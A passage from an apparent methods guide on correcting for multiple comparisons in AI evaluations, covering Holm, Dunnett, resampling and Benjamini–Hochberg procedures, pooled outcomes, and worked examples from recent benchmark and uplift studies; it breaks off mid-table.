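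### What Holm's correction did in recent evaluations

In *evalci*, a paper on a software package for comparing models, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the published accuracies of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chandrahas applied Holm's correction across all 36 pairs of models. Of the eight pairs next to each other in the ranking, five differed significantly. The other three had gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

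The three values are identical because adjusted p-values can't decrease as the original p-values increase. These pairs had the three largest of the 36 p-values, so the procedure multiplied them by 3, 2 and 1. The first product was 0.065, which implies an original p-value of about 0.022. The other two products were lower, so the procedure raised them to 0.065. A standard test on the published accuracies gives uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for all three pairs, so without a correction every difference in the ranking would have looked statistically significant.

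Under Holm's procedure, the size of the family hardly mattered here. The adjusted p-value is 0.065 whether the family includes all 36 pairs or only the eight neighbouring ones. Holm's procedure tests the clearest differences first, and once those pass, the same three pairs remain in either case, so a large family makes little difference when most of its effects are obvious. Bonferroni would have turned the unadjusted p-value of 0.022 into 0.78 with 36 pairs, or 0.17 with eight.

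Still, 36 was the right number, because nobody knows which models will rank next to each other until the results are in. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt a model to many languages, corrects for all 28 pairs of its eight systems for the same reason. The paper acknowledges that this is stricter than a planned comparison of a few finalists with the base model would have been.

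Only the overall accuracies were public, so for the *evalci* result Chandrahas had to treat the models as if each had answered a separate set of questions. A test that compared the models question by question would normally detect smaller differences, so the full data would probably leave at most three neighbouring pairs undecided.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) studied why models often fail to point out mistakes in their own reasoning. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word in one of four forms: two versions of a user message, a tool output, or a stored memory. They compared each form with a baseline in which the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. They did this for twelve combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each, which made 48 comparisons.

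Before correction, 31 of the 48 tests were significant, compared with the 2.4 that chance alone would produce on average. After Holm's correction, 28 remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's only significant result, an increase of 23.3 percentage points in how often it pointed out the mistake, was no longer significant, so the number of combinations with at least one significant result fell from ten to nine. The main conclusion barely changed, since 27 of the results had p-values below 0.001 and would also have passed Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00104. Holm's correction almost certainly kept just one more result than Bonferroni's would have.

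The correction was useful mainly for the weaker results. A reader interested in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would have drawn a different conclusion from the uncorrected table, but a result that is no longer significant after correction doesn't show that the model is unaffected. For example, *CADEngBench* (2026), a test of models on engineering design, compared eight models in 28 pairs and found no significant differences on the physical simulation tasks after Holm's correction. The paper attributes this to a lack of evidence, partly because fewer simulation results were available, and doesn't claim that the models perform equally well.

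When a study has a small sample and many comparisons, correcting for them can make a significant result impossible. *Language Unalignability* (2026) made sixteen comparisons of translation methods, each across nine models. Its test measures how extreme the nine observed differences are among the 2⁹, or 512, ways of giving them plus and minus signs. Even if all nine models agree, two of the 512 arrangements are equally extreme, so the p-value can't be below 2/512. Correcting for sixteen comparisons multiplies this minimum by sixteen, giving 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. For this reason, the paper instead reports effect sizes and the number of models that agree. A tenth model would have halved the smallest possible adjusted p-value to 0.031.

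The same limit applies to tests that shuffle the data at random, because the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of shuffles. With 999 shuffles it is 0.001, so no result could be significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than fifty tests. Running more shuffles solves that problem, but it wouldn't have helped with only nine models.

### Many models against one baseline

Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. When the evaluator knows how the tests depend on each other, a looser threshold can give the same protection. The classic case is comparing several new models with one existing model. If the existing model happens to score low, every new model looks better by comparison. With equal sample sizes and independent samples, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

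Charles Dunnett worked out the exact thresholds for this design in 1955. An evaluator divides each new model's difference from the baseline by its standard error, then compares each ratio with the threshold that the largest ratio would exceed only 5% of the time if no model differed from the baseline. The calculation uses the known correlation between the differences and assumes normally distributed scores with the same variance in every group.

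Holm gives figures for comparing nine treatments with one control, with four observations each. A single one-sided test requires a difference of 1.70 standard errors. Dunnett's test requires 2.54 (a p-value of about 0.008), and Bonferroni's requires 2.71 (a p-value of 0.0056). A stepwise version of Dunnett's test lowers the requirement after each significant result, from 2.54 down to 1.70, just as Holm's procedure relaxes Bonferroni's.

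The gain is modest, and the assumptions often don't fit AI evaluations. Many scores are pass or fail, and models usually answer the same questions, which changes the correlations. Holm's procedure needs only a valid p-value for each comparison, so an evaluator can use it with a test designed for pass/fail data and shared questions. It also handles models with different numbers of observations. Dunnett's tables had no values for that case in 1979, but software now calculates them.

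Tukey's test limits the chance of any false positive when every pair of models is compared, as Dunnett's test does when each model is compared with a baseline. Mandujano Reyes notes that its error rate is exact only if every model has the same number of independent observations. If questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, the error rate is approximate, and Mandujano Reyes recommends Holm or Bonferroni to anyone who needs a guaranteed limit.

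### Learning the dependence from the data

In an uplift study, nobody knows beforehand how strongly the tasks are correlated. Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020), in *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, show how much knowing this could help. They calculated the threshold that 100 one-sided tests would need for a family-wise error rate of 5%, for different levels of correlation between every pair of tests.

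| Correlation | Threshold for each of 100 tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 0.75 | 0.0032 |
| 0.9 | 0.0089 |
| 0.95 | 0.0149 |
| 1 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni threshold stays at 0.0005 regardless of correlation, so it is almost right for weak correlations and far too strict for strong ones. For twenty tests with a correlation of 0.5, a threshold that accounts for the correlation would be about 0.004 instead of Bonferroni's 0.0025. On the invented list, the third result would pass easily but the fourth, at 0.006, would not. Accounting for moderate correlation therefore wouldn't add anything here to the results that already pass under Holm's procedure.

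Peter Westfall and Stanley Young published a method in 1993 that estimates the dependence by resampling, which means creating many artificial datasets from the real one. For an uplift study with two groups, it can work like this:

1. Keep each participant's twenty scores together, but shuffle which participants belong to the model group.
2. Recalculate the p-values for all twenty tasks and record the smallest.
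3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. For each task, find the share of shuffles in which the smallest p-value was at or below the task's real one. This share is the adjusted p-value.

Shuffling the group labels removes any effect of the model, because the labels no longer indicate who used it. Each participant's twenty scores stay together, so the correlations between tasks remain. If the tasks are strongly correlated, the smallest of the twenty p-values is seldom much lower than the others, so the correction is mild. If the tasks are unrelated, the correction is close to Bonferroni's.

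In a stepwise version, the evaluator drops the task with the strongest result once it passes, then uses the smallest p-value among the remaining nineteen. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that a wide range of stepwise procedures, including Holm's, control the familywise error rate under two conditions. The thresholds must never become stricter as results pass, and each step must control the error rate when everything that has already passed is a real effect.

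Resampling has another advantage with pass/fail data. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) points out that the Westfall–Young resampling procedure doesn't assume that p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. P-values from pass/fail counts usually aren't, and the actual false positive rate falls below the threshold. Resampling accounts for this gap, which Bonferroni's correction ignores.

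*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) compared the procedure in simulations with an ideal one that uses the true dependence. In data with correlated blocks, both had family-wise error rates between 4% and 7%. The paper attributes this spread to the limited number of simulations. The stepwise versions of all the methods detected only slightly more effects than the single-step versions, because the simulated data had many tests and few real effects.

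The Westfall–Young procedure relies on an assumption called subset pivotality. Roughly, the distribution of results for any group of tests must not depend on whether the other tests have real effects. This assumption can fail when an evaluator compares three models with each other. Suppose the evaluator shuffles the scores of models A, B and C together, and C is much worse than the others. The shuffled scores for A and B then include some of C's poor scores, so they no longer show how A and B would differ by chance. According to Clarke and colleagues, the procedure has only weak control when the assumption fails.

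Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf removed this assumption in 2005. In their procedure, the evaluator draws new samples from the original participants with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. For each new sample, the evaluator calculates the difference between the groups on every task, subtracts the difference found in the original data, and divides by the standard error. The subtraction leaves only chance variation, centred on zero, whether or not the task has a real effect. The largest of the twenty values in each sample shows how large the most extreme result could be by chance. A task is significant if its original result exceeds 95% of these maximums. The evaluator then repeats the comparison with the remaining tasks until no more are significant.

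The guarantee holds only for large samples, because a small sample may misrepresent the dependence between tests. Clarke and colleagues point out that Bonferroni and Holm also need large samples for their guarantees to hold when the p-values are approximate.

### Comparing the corrections by simulation

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* tested how these methods behave at sample sizes common in AI evaluations. It compared eleven strategies for its software package, evalstats, on simulated evaluations in which 3, 5, 10 or 20 models or prompts were scored on the same 15 to 1,000 questions. The scores were pass/fail, continuous, or ratings from 1 to 5. The next table gives averages over all these sizes. Power here means the chance that the best model differs significantly from every other model.

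| Correction | Family-wise error, pass/fail | Family-wise error, continuous | Power, pass/fail | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 3.1% | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Hochberg | 2.3% | 3.2% | 22.0% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 3.1% | 22.8% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 4.0% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 4.9% | 22.9% | 41.6% |

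Shaffer's procedure is a version of Holm's for comparing all pairs of models. Three models, A, B and C, form three pairs. If A and B differ, C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining pairs can be equal. After the first significant difference, the threshold can therefore rise from 0.05/3 to 0.05, whereas Holm's would rise only to 0.05/2.

The resampling methods use more of the permitted 5%, but they gain almost nothing over Shaffer's procedure and only about two percentage points over Bonferroni's. Evaluators who have chosen to control the family-wise error rate will therefore usually learn more by adding questions than by using a better correction. That may not apply to an uplift study with two groups and twenty strongly correlated tasks. Shaffer's logic doesn't help there, because the model could help with any combination of tasks. Resampling might help more, because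 the dependence between tasks could be much stronger than the dependence between comparisons of pairs of models.

The resampling methods controlled the error rate less reliably with small samples. In tests on real pass/fail data, Romano–Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8% with 10 questions, and Westfall–Young reached 6.9% with 50 questions in the artificial data. With continuous scores and 15 questions, Romano–Wolf was too conservative, with a rate of 1.2%. The paper recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more questions and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. It also recommends Shaffer's if any model has fewer than five passes or fewer than five failures. This exception matters for safety tests, where a model may refuse 198 of 200 harmful requests, leaving only two failures despite the large sample.

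### Confidence intervals for all tasks together

Simultaneous confidence intervals show how large each effect might be, which adjusted p-values don't. An evaluator widens the intervals until there is at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains its true value. With twenty tasks, the Bonferroni version gives each task a 99.75% interval, because the twenty 0.25% chances of missing the true value add up to 5%. If the estimates are normally distributed, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, which makes it 54% wider.

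Suppose the third task on the invented list, with a p-value of 0.0026, shows an improvement of 12 percentage points. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from about 4 to 20 points, while the simultaneous interval runs from just below zero to 24.

A result can be significant under Holm's procedure even when its simultaneous interval includes zero, without any error in the analysis. Holm explains that his procedure can't produce narrower intervals than Bonferroni's. Its looser thresholds depend on other tasks' results already being significant, but constructing an interval requires testing each possible value of the effect separately, and then the procedure is equivalent to Bonferroni's. An evaluator who reports Holm-adjusted p-values beside simultaneous intervals should therefore warn readers that the two will sometimes conflict.

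Šidák's formula gives slightly narrower intervals, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends it for fewer than 100 questions. In the paper's simulations, these intervals were all correct at least 95% of the time on average for every type of score and sample size, and 89.7% of the time in the worst scenario. Intervals from a resampling method did much worse on pass/fail scores. With 15 questions, they were all correct only 78% of the time, and only 3.3% of the time in one scenario. A model can easily pass every question when there are so few, and resampling identical scores makes the result look perfectly certain.

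The wider simultaneous intervals are useful when readers will pick out the most striking task. A reader who quotes the highest of twenty ordinary intervals is likely to quote one that misses the true value. Simultaneous intervals account for this selection, because whenever all twenty contain their true values, so does the one the reader picks.

### When this error rate suits a safety evaluation

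Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when there are few comparisons and a single false positive would do serious harm, for example by delaying a release or leading to a public claim that one model is safer than a named competitor.

The number of comparisons must be small because correcting for more of them reduces power. The next table shows how often a test with the Bonferroni correction would detect an effect that a single two-sided test at 0.05 would detect 80% of the time.

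| Comparisons | Threshold | Power | Extra participants needed to restore 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 80% | None |
| 5 | 0.01 | 59% | 49% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 50% | 70% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 41% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 25% | 138% |

A study that makes five comparisons instead of one needs about 50% more participants, which a well-funded developer might manage. With twenty comparisons, it needs almost twice as many, or it will miss most effects of this size. Holm's procedure recovers some of the lost statistical power if several tasks have large effects, and resampling recovers some if the tasks are strongly correlated.

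For a screen of a hundred tasks, this protection usually makes the tests miss too many real dangers. At that sample size, they would miss three out of four, to avoid false alarms that a follow-up test could have caught. Controlling the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits such a screen better.

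## Limiting the share of findings that are false

Suppose a model has real effects on two of twenty tasks, and each test has 80% power to detect them. Without a correction, a study using a 5% significance threshold will find an average of 1.6 real effects, plus 0.9 false positives from the other eighteen tasks. Over many such studies, 36% of all significant results would be false (0.9 out of 2.5). The false discovery rate is the average of the false share in each study. It is lower, about 29%, because studies with many false positives count for more in the pooled figure.

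If an evaluator investigated every significant result, over a third of that work would go to chance findings. The Bonferroni correction would prevent nearly all of this wasted work, but it would reduce power to 41%, and the evaluator would find only 0.8 real effects per study on average. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of findings that are false. They point out that this rate is smaller than the family-wise error rate when some effects are real, so a procedure that limits it can be less strict.

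### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k a threshold of k × alpha/m. With twenty tasks, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on, up to 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Call that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant. If no p-value meets its threshold, call nothing significant.

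The next table applies it to the invented uplift study with twenty tasks. The adjusted p-values assume that the twelve results not shown all have p-values above 0.12.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Adjusted p-value | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.0050 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | Yes |
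| 5 | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.044 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.0150 | 0.070 | No |
| 7 | 0.034 | 0.0175 | 0.097 | No |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.0200 | 0.120 | No |

Five results are significant, compared with three under Holm's procedure and two under Bonferroni's.

The thresholds come from estimating the share of accepted results that are false. If the evaluator accepted every p-value up to 0.011, chance would produce at most 20 × 0.011, or 0.22, false positives on average. Five results have p-values that small, so the estimated false share is 0.22/5, or 4.4%. Accepting the sixth result would raise the estimate to 0.42/6, or 7%, which is above the 5% target. These estimates are the adjusted p-values in the table, except that a result takes the estimate for a larger p-value if that estimate is smaller.

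A p-value above its own threshold is still significant if a later one in the ranking is below its threshold. If the five smallest p-values were all 0.012, the first four would be above their thresholds, but the fifth would be below its threshold of 0.0125, so all five would be significant. Five p-values this small in one study are harder to explain by chance than one.

The proof is short when the tests are independent. For a task on which the model has no effect, let R be the number of significant results the study would have if this task were one of them. R depends only on the other nineteen p-values. The task is a false positive if its own p-value is at most 0.0025 × R, which happens with probability 0.0025 × R, and it then makes up 1/R of the findings. On average, it therefore adds 0.0025 × R × 1/R = 0.0025 to the false share, whatever R is. Eighteen such tasks add 4.5%.

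In general, the false discovery rate is at most alpha times the share of tasks without a real effect. However, *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that this share is usually unknown.

The procedure gains more power when more effects are real. With two real effects among twenty tasks, it detects each about 46% of the time, only slightly more often than Bonferroni's 41%. With ten real effects of the same size, it detects each about 66% of the time, because each clear result loosens the threshold for the others.

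### Estimating how many effects are real

If most effects in a study are real, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is stricter than it needs to be. John Storey's q-values, introduced in 2002, correct for this by estimating the number of tasks without an effect. P-values from such tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them are above 0.5. In a simple version, the evaluator doubles the number of p-values above 0.5 to get the estimate.

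Suppose six of the twenty p-values are above 0.5. The estimated number of tasks without an effect is then twelve, or 60% of the total, and each q-value is 60% of the adjusted p-value in the table. The sixth result drops from 0.070 to 0.042 and becomes significant. But if eight p-values were above 0.5, the sixth result's q-value would be 0.056, which is not significant. The estimate is too rough to rely on with only twenty tasks, and q-values make more sense with hundreds.

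Q-values can also be unreliable when tests are correlated. In *Effects of dependence in high-dimensional multiple testing problems*, Kim and van de Wiel (2008) simulated several patterns of correlation and found that q-values did not adequately control the false discovery rate. Some papers use "q-value" to mean an ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value, so it helps to check how a paper defines the term. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a study of whether models' preferences are consistent, uses it this way.

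### When the tasks are correlated

The proof above assumes that the other p-values give no information about the one in question. Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the 5% limit also holds under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a strong result on one task never makes strong results on the others less likely. One-sided tests on positively correlated, normally distributed scores meet this condition, so an uplift study that gives the same people every task will often come close.

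Without such a condition, the false discovery rate can be much higher, as *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) explains. The worst-case limit is larger by a factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For twenty tests the factor is about 3.6, so a nominal 5% rate could be as high as 18%.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides every threshold by this factor, which keeps the rate within 5% however the tests depend on one another. In the invented study, the thresholds for the two smallest p-values become 0.0007 and 0.0014. Only the result with a p-value of 0.0004 is significant.

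Holm's procedure gave three significant results in the same data, and it too is valid for any dependence between the tests. It limits the family-wise error rate, and therefore also the false discovery rate, which can never be higher because the false share of findings is at most one and is zero in any study without a false positive. An evaluator with twenty tasks who doesn't know how they are related would therefore do better with Holm's procedure here. With twenty tests, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are looser than Holm's only for the fifth- to sixteenth-smallest p-values, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure rarely helps in a study with few findings.

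Two common designs fall outside the positive-dependence condition. When an evaluator compares models in pairs, a lucky score for model B raises B's measured advantage over C and lowers A's measured advantage over B. And if participants divide a fixed number of hours among tasks, extra time on one leaves less for the rest. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can also fail for correlated two-sided tests, even with normally distributed data, according to a paper cited in *Why the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise and when it does not* (2026). *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) addresses the size of this problem.

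These failures seem to be uncommon in practice. According to *On empirical distribution function of high-dimensional Gaussian vector components* (2012), many researchers have reported that dependence hardly affects the procedure's false discovery rate. Correlation is a bigger problem for interpreting that rate.

### An average over studies

A false discovery rate of 5% means that the share of findings that are false would average 5% over many repetitions of a study. The share in any one study can be higher. In a study with five findings, for example, it can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on.

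When tests are correlated, the share of findings that are false in a single study can be far from the average. If the other eighteen tests in the study with two real effects are perfectly correlated, they always give the same p-value. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then produces no false positives in about nineteen studies out of twenty. In the twentieth, all eighteen tasks come out significant, and at least 90% of the findings are false. The false discovery rate is still 4.5%, as it was with independent tests.

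*A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion* (2021) calls this behaviour "bursty" and warns that controlling the average can give researchers false confidence in their findings. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about large biological datasets in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*.

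Ajayi and her co-authors explain the false discovery rate correctly in the main text, but in an appendix they describe it as if it limited the share of false findings in each study. They used an AI model to expand statements from an earlier study into sets of seven, ordered from the least to the most desirable version of an outcome, and kept 100 sets. Models then chose between these statements and 30 fixed alternatives. For each model and set, the researchers tested whether a statement's place in the order helped predict the model's choices, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across that model's sets.

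The main text says that they expect at most 5% of the significant sets to be false discoveries "on average". The appendix says that if k sets are significant, the procedure "guarantees that no more than" 5% of k, rounded up, "are expected to be false discoveries". Despite the word "expected", this is a claim about the k findings in one particular study, which the procedure can't guarantee. All the sets share the same 30 alternatives, so false positives could well occur together.

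The error makes little difference to their conclusion. About 95% of the sets were significant for the average model, whereas chance alone would produce about 5% even without a correction. Nearly all the sets must have had a real effect, so few of the significant results could be false.

The choice of procedure mattered much more. Ajayi and colleagues calculated each p-value from 200 random shuffles, so none could be below 1/201, or just under 0.005. With 100 tests, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0005, and Holm's procedure starts at the same value, so neither could have produced a finding, however strong the effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs only ten sets at the minimum p-value to produce findings, because its threshold at rank ten is 0.005.

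### What the procedure did in three evaluations

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds each worked in one condition. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

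The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. The model group scored higher on seven of the eight task sets, and the difference on the eighth was not significant.

Zhang and colleagues describe using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in their analysis of what participants wrote, which covers measures such as the length and clarity of answers, the number of sources, and expressions of confidence or frustration. They corrected each measure separately across the task sets, so word count is one family of at most eight tests and clarity is another. In their methods, they describe no correction for the accuracy comparisons.

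This arrangement limits the false discovery rate for each measure separately. If models had no effect on any of the 22 measures in the results table, each family would have up to a 5% chance of a false positive, and about one of the 22 families would contain one. A reader who scans all the measures for interesting differences also needs to correct across measures.

The table of overall effects seems to include an adjustment for multiple comparisons. Its second-largest p-value rises from 0.687 to 0.711 after adjustment, which is what the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives for the second-largest of 30 tests. Several other rows are also consistent with 30 tests. Of the 22 measures shown, 15 were significant before the adjustment, and all 15 remained significant. With Bonferroni's correction, only five or six would have.

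The paper does not describe a correction for accuracy, but one would probably change little. The interval around the overall odds ratio implies a p-value far below one in a million, so no reasonable correction would change that result. For the separate task sets, seven significant differences out of eight would give a Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of about 0.044, barely stricter than 0.05.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) applied both the Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm procedures to the same data and got very different results for one part of its test. The test measures whether models act on needs that users imply but don't state. One of its three components, Recovery, measures whether a model offers something useful after the user has indicated that the task is finished. The researchers tested 16 models and calculated the correlations among the three components and six standard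 benchmarks, 36 pairs in all.

| Correlations | Pairs | Significant without correction | After Benjamini–Hochberg | After Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 36 | 33 | 33 | 26 |
| Recovery with standard benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure removed nothing because almost every other correlation was strong. With 33 significant results out of 36, its threshold was about 0.046. Holm's procedure stopped at a threshold of 0.005, so the three Recovery results must have had p-values between the two thresholds. Applied to the six Recovery correlations alone, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have kept all three results only if their largest p-value was 0.025 or less.

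A weakness of the false discovery rate is that clear effects elsewhere in the family make it easier for doubtful ones to pass. If the evaluator in the invented study added twenty tasks on which the model's effect was already obvious, the sixth result, with a p-value of 0.021, would become significant although nothing about that task had changed. The 5% rate applies to the list of findings as a whole, so the false share may be much higher among only the hacking tasks on the list, or only the surprising findings.

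Harfi and colleagues treat the lack of significant results after Holm's correction as evidence that Recovery measures something the standard benchmarks miss. But a strict correction makes correlations harder to detect, so it favours their claim. With only 16 models, a substantial correlation could easily fail to reach significance, and they advise caution for this reason. Their direct comparison is better evidence. On average, the standard benchmarks had a correlation of 0.83 with each other and 0.51 with Recovery, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.08 to 0.57.

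The procedure can also remove most of a study's findings. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, 11 of 60 tests were significant before correction and only two after Benjamini–Hochberg. Chance would produce about three of the 11, an estimated false share of 27%. The procedure would have kept all 11 only if their largest p-value had been below about 0.009. The paper presents the two remaining results as confirmed and the other patterns as exploratory, so readers can see possible leads without mistaking them for established effects.

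### Choosing which tasks to follow up

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a screen of many tasks if the evaluator will retest the significant ones on new data. Missing a real effect can then be worse than running an unnecessary retest, because nobody will look again at the task where the effect was missed.

The next table gives the approximate average results of several rules for a hypothetical screen of a hundred independent tasks. Twenty of the tasks have real effects, each large enough for a single uncorrected test to detect it 80% of the time.

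| Rule | Real effects found, out of 20 | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 4 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 5 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 5% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 13 | 1.2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20% | 15 | 3 |

At the usual 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds twice as many real effects as Bonferroni's correction but still misses half of them. A screen can use a higher rate. Raising it to 20% would find about five more real dangers but add two or three unnecessary follow-ups, which is worthwhile if a follow-up takes an afternoon of automated testing. If each one requires recruiting another hundred participants, 5% or 10% may be more sensible. The evaluator should choose the rate before seeing the results, because afterward it is easy to pick one that includes or excludes a particular task.

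Without correction, this screen does only slightly better than it does with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 20%, and it has about one more false positive. The difference would be larger if fewer effects were real. If none were real, an uncorrected screen would still flag five tasks on average, whereas the procedure at 20% would flag nothing in four screens out of five.

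## Asking one pooled question instead of many

Corrections keep every test but require stronger evidence from each one. An evaluator can instead pool the tasks into one result before testing. Twenty pooled tasks need only one test, which can use the full 0.05 threshold. The answer is less specific, though, and pooling can hide an effect confined to one task.

An evaluator can pool results by adding up the scores, counting only the people who succeed on several tasks, or fitting a statistical model that estimates the effects on all tasks together.

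### Adding up the scores

The simplest pooled result is a total or average across tasks, like the total accuracy score in OpenAI's 2024 biological risk study. If the tasks use different scales, the evaluator should first divide each task's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary, so that a task marked out of 100 doesn't outweigh one marked out of ten.

Averaging increases power because a person's good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancels out. Suppose an uplift study has 25 people per group and five tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between scores on any two tasks. The model raises scores on every task by 0.5 standard deviations, and the evaluator uses one-sided tests. The power of the pooled test, using a normal approximation, follows in four steps:

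1. The average of five standardised scores has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5, or 0.44, so its standard deviation is 0.66.
2. The model raises the average by 0.5, which is 0.75 of the average's own standard deviation.
3. With 25 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations. The expected result is therefore about 2.67 standard errors above zero.
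4. The test requires 1.645 standard errors, and the chance of exceeding that is about 85%.

On a single task, the expected result is 1.77 standard errors above zero, but the Bonferroni correction for five tests requires 2.33, so each test has only about 29% power.

Separate tests are more likely than the pooled test to detect an effect concentrated in one task. If the model raises scores on one task by 0.9 standard deviations and has no effect on the other four, the average rises by only 0.18. The pooled test then has about 25% power, while the corrected test on the affected task has about 80%.

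| Real effects | Pooled test | Each corrected test on an affected task | At least one affected task detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on all five tasks | 85% | 29% | 70% |
| 0.5 on four tasks | 69% | 29% | 64% |
| 0.5 on three tasks | 48% | 29% | 57% |
| 0.9 on one task | 25% | 80% | 80% |

The last column is the fairer comparison for an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model helps with anything. By that comparison, pooling does clearly better when the model helps with all five tasks, but worse once it helps with only three.

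Correlation between tasks reduces the benefit of pooling because each added task provides less new information. With an effect of 0.5 on every task, the pooled test would have 99% power if the scores were uncorrelated, and 69% at a correlation of 0.6. Effects in opposite directions are a bigger problem, because if a model helps with two tasks and misleads people on two others, the average may not change at all.

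An evaluator who doesn't know which pattern to expect can split alpha, testing the average at 0.025 and each of the five tasks at 0.005. The pooled test then has 76% power when every task has an effect of 0.5, and the separate test has 73% power when one task has an effect of 0.9. Both figures are seven to nine percentage points lower than if all of alpha had gone to the right test, which seems acceptable for protection against choosing the wrong one.

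A significant average also doesn't show which tasks the model helps with. Testing each task at 0.05 after finding a significant average gives only weak control of the family-wise error rate, so the follow-up tests still need a correction.

Pooling can also make a result look more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) analyses 20 runs of an AI agent on each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but accounting for there being only 20 tasks raises it to 7.3. More runs on the same tasks would keep shrinking the first figure, but they wouldn't show how the agent does on other tasks.

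NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The larger standard error is right for that population, but the smaller one is much closer to right if the question is only about those 20 tasks.

A plain average also gives a poorly measured task as much influence as a well-measured one. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) simulates two models of different ability on three sets of questions, one of them small. The 95% interval for the difference in average accuracy runs from −5.9 to 1.0 percentage points. This range includes zero, so the comparison doesn't detect the real difference. Noise from the small set is part of the reason, and the paper recommends a hierarchical model to reduce it.

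### Requiring success on several tasks

A composite outcome counts a person as successful only if they succeed on every task in a set. The FDA calls this a multi-component endpoint. Its example is a diabetes treatment that works for a patient only if it both brings blood sugar into the normal range and eliminates episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the agency's guidance, notes that the effects on each component of a composite outcome still need careful examination.

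This kind of outcome suits a danger that requires completing every step in a chain. Someone who can do only two of three necessary tasks may pose little threat, but would still raise an average score.

Requiring success on every task lowers the success rate, because the rates for independent tasks multiply. If people succeed on each of three independent tasks half the time, 12.5% succeed on all three. If a model raises each rate to 60%, the composite rate rises to 21.6%. The next table shows how many people each group would need for 80% power, at these success rates and for harder tasks with the same relative improvement.

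| Success rate on each of three tasks | All three tasks (composite) | Average across the tasks | One task, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
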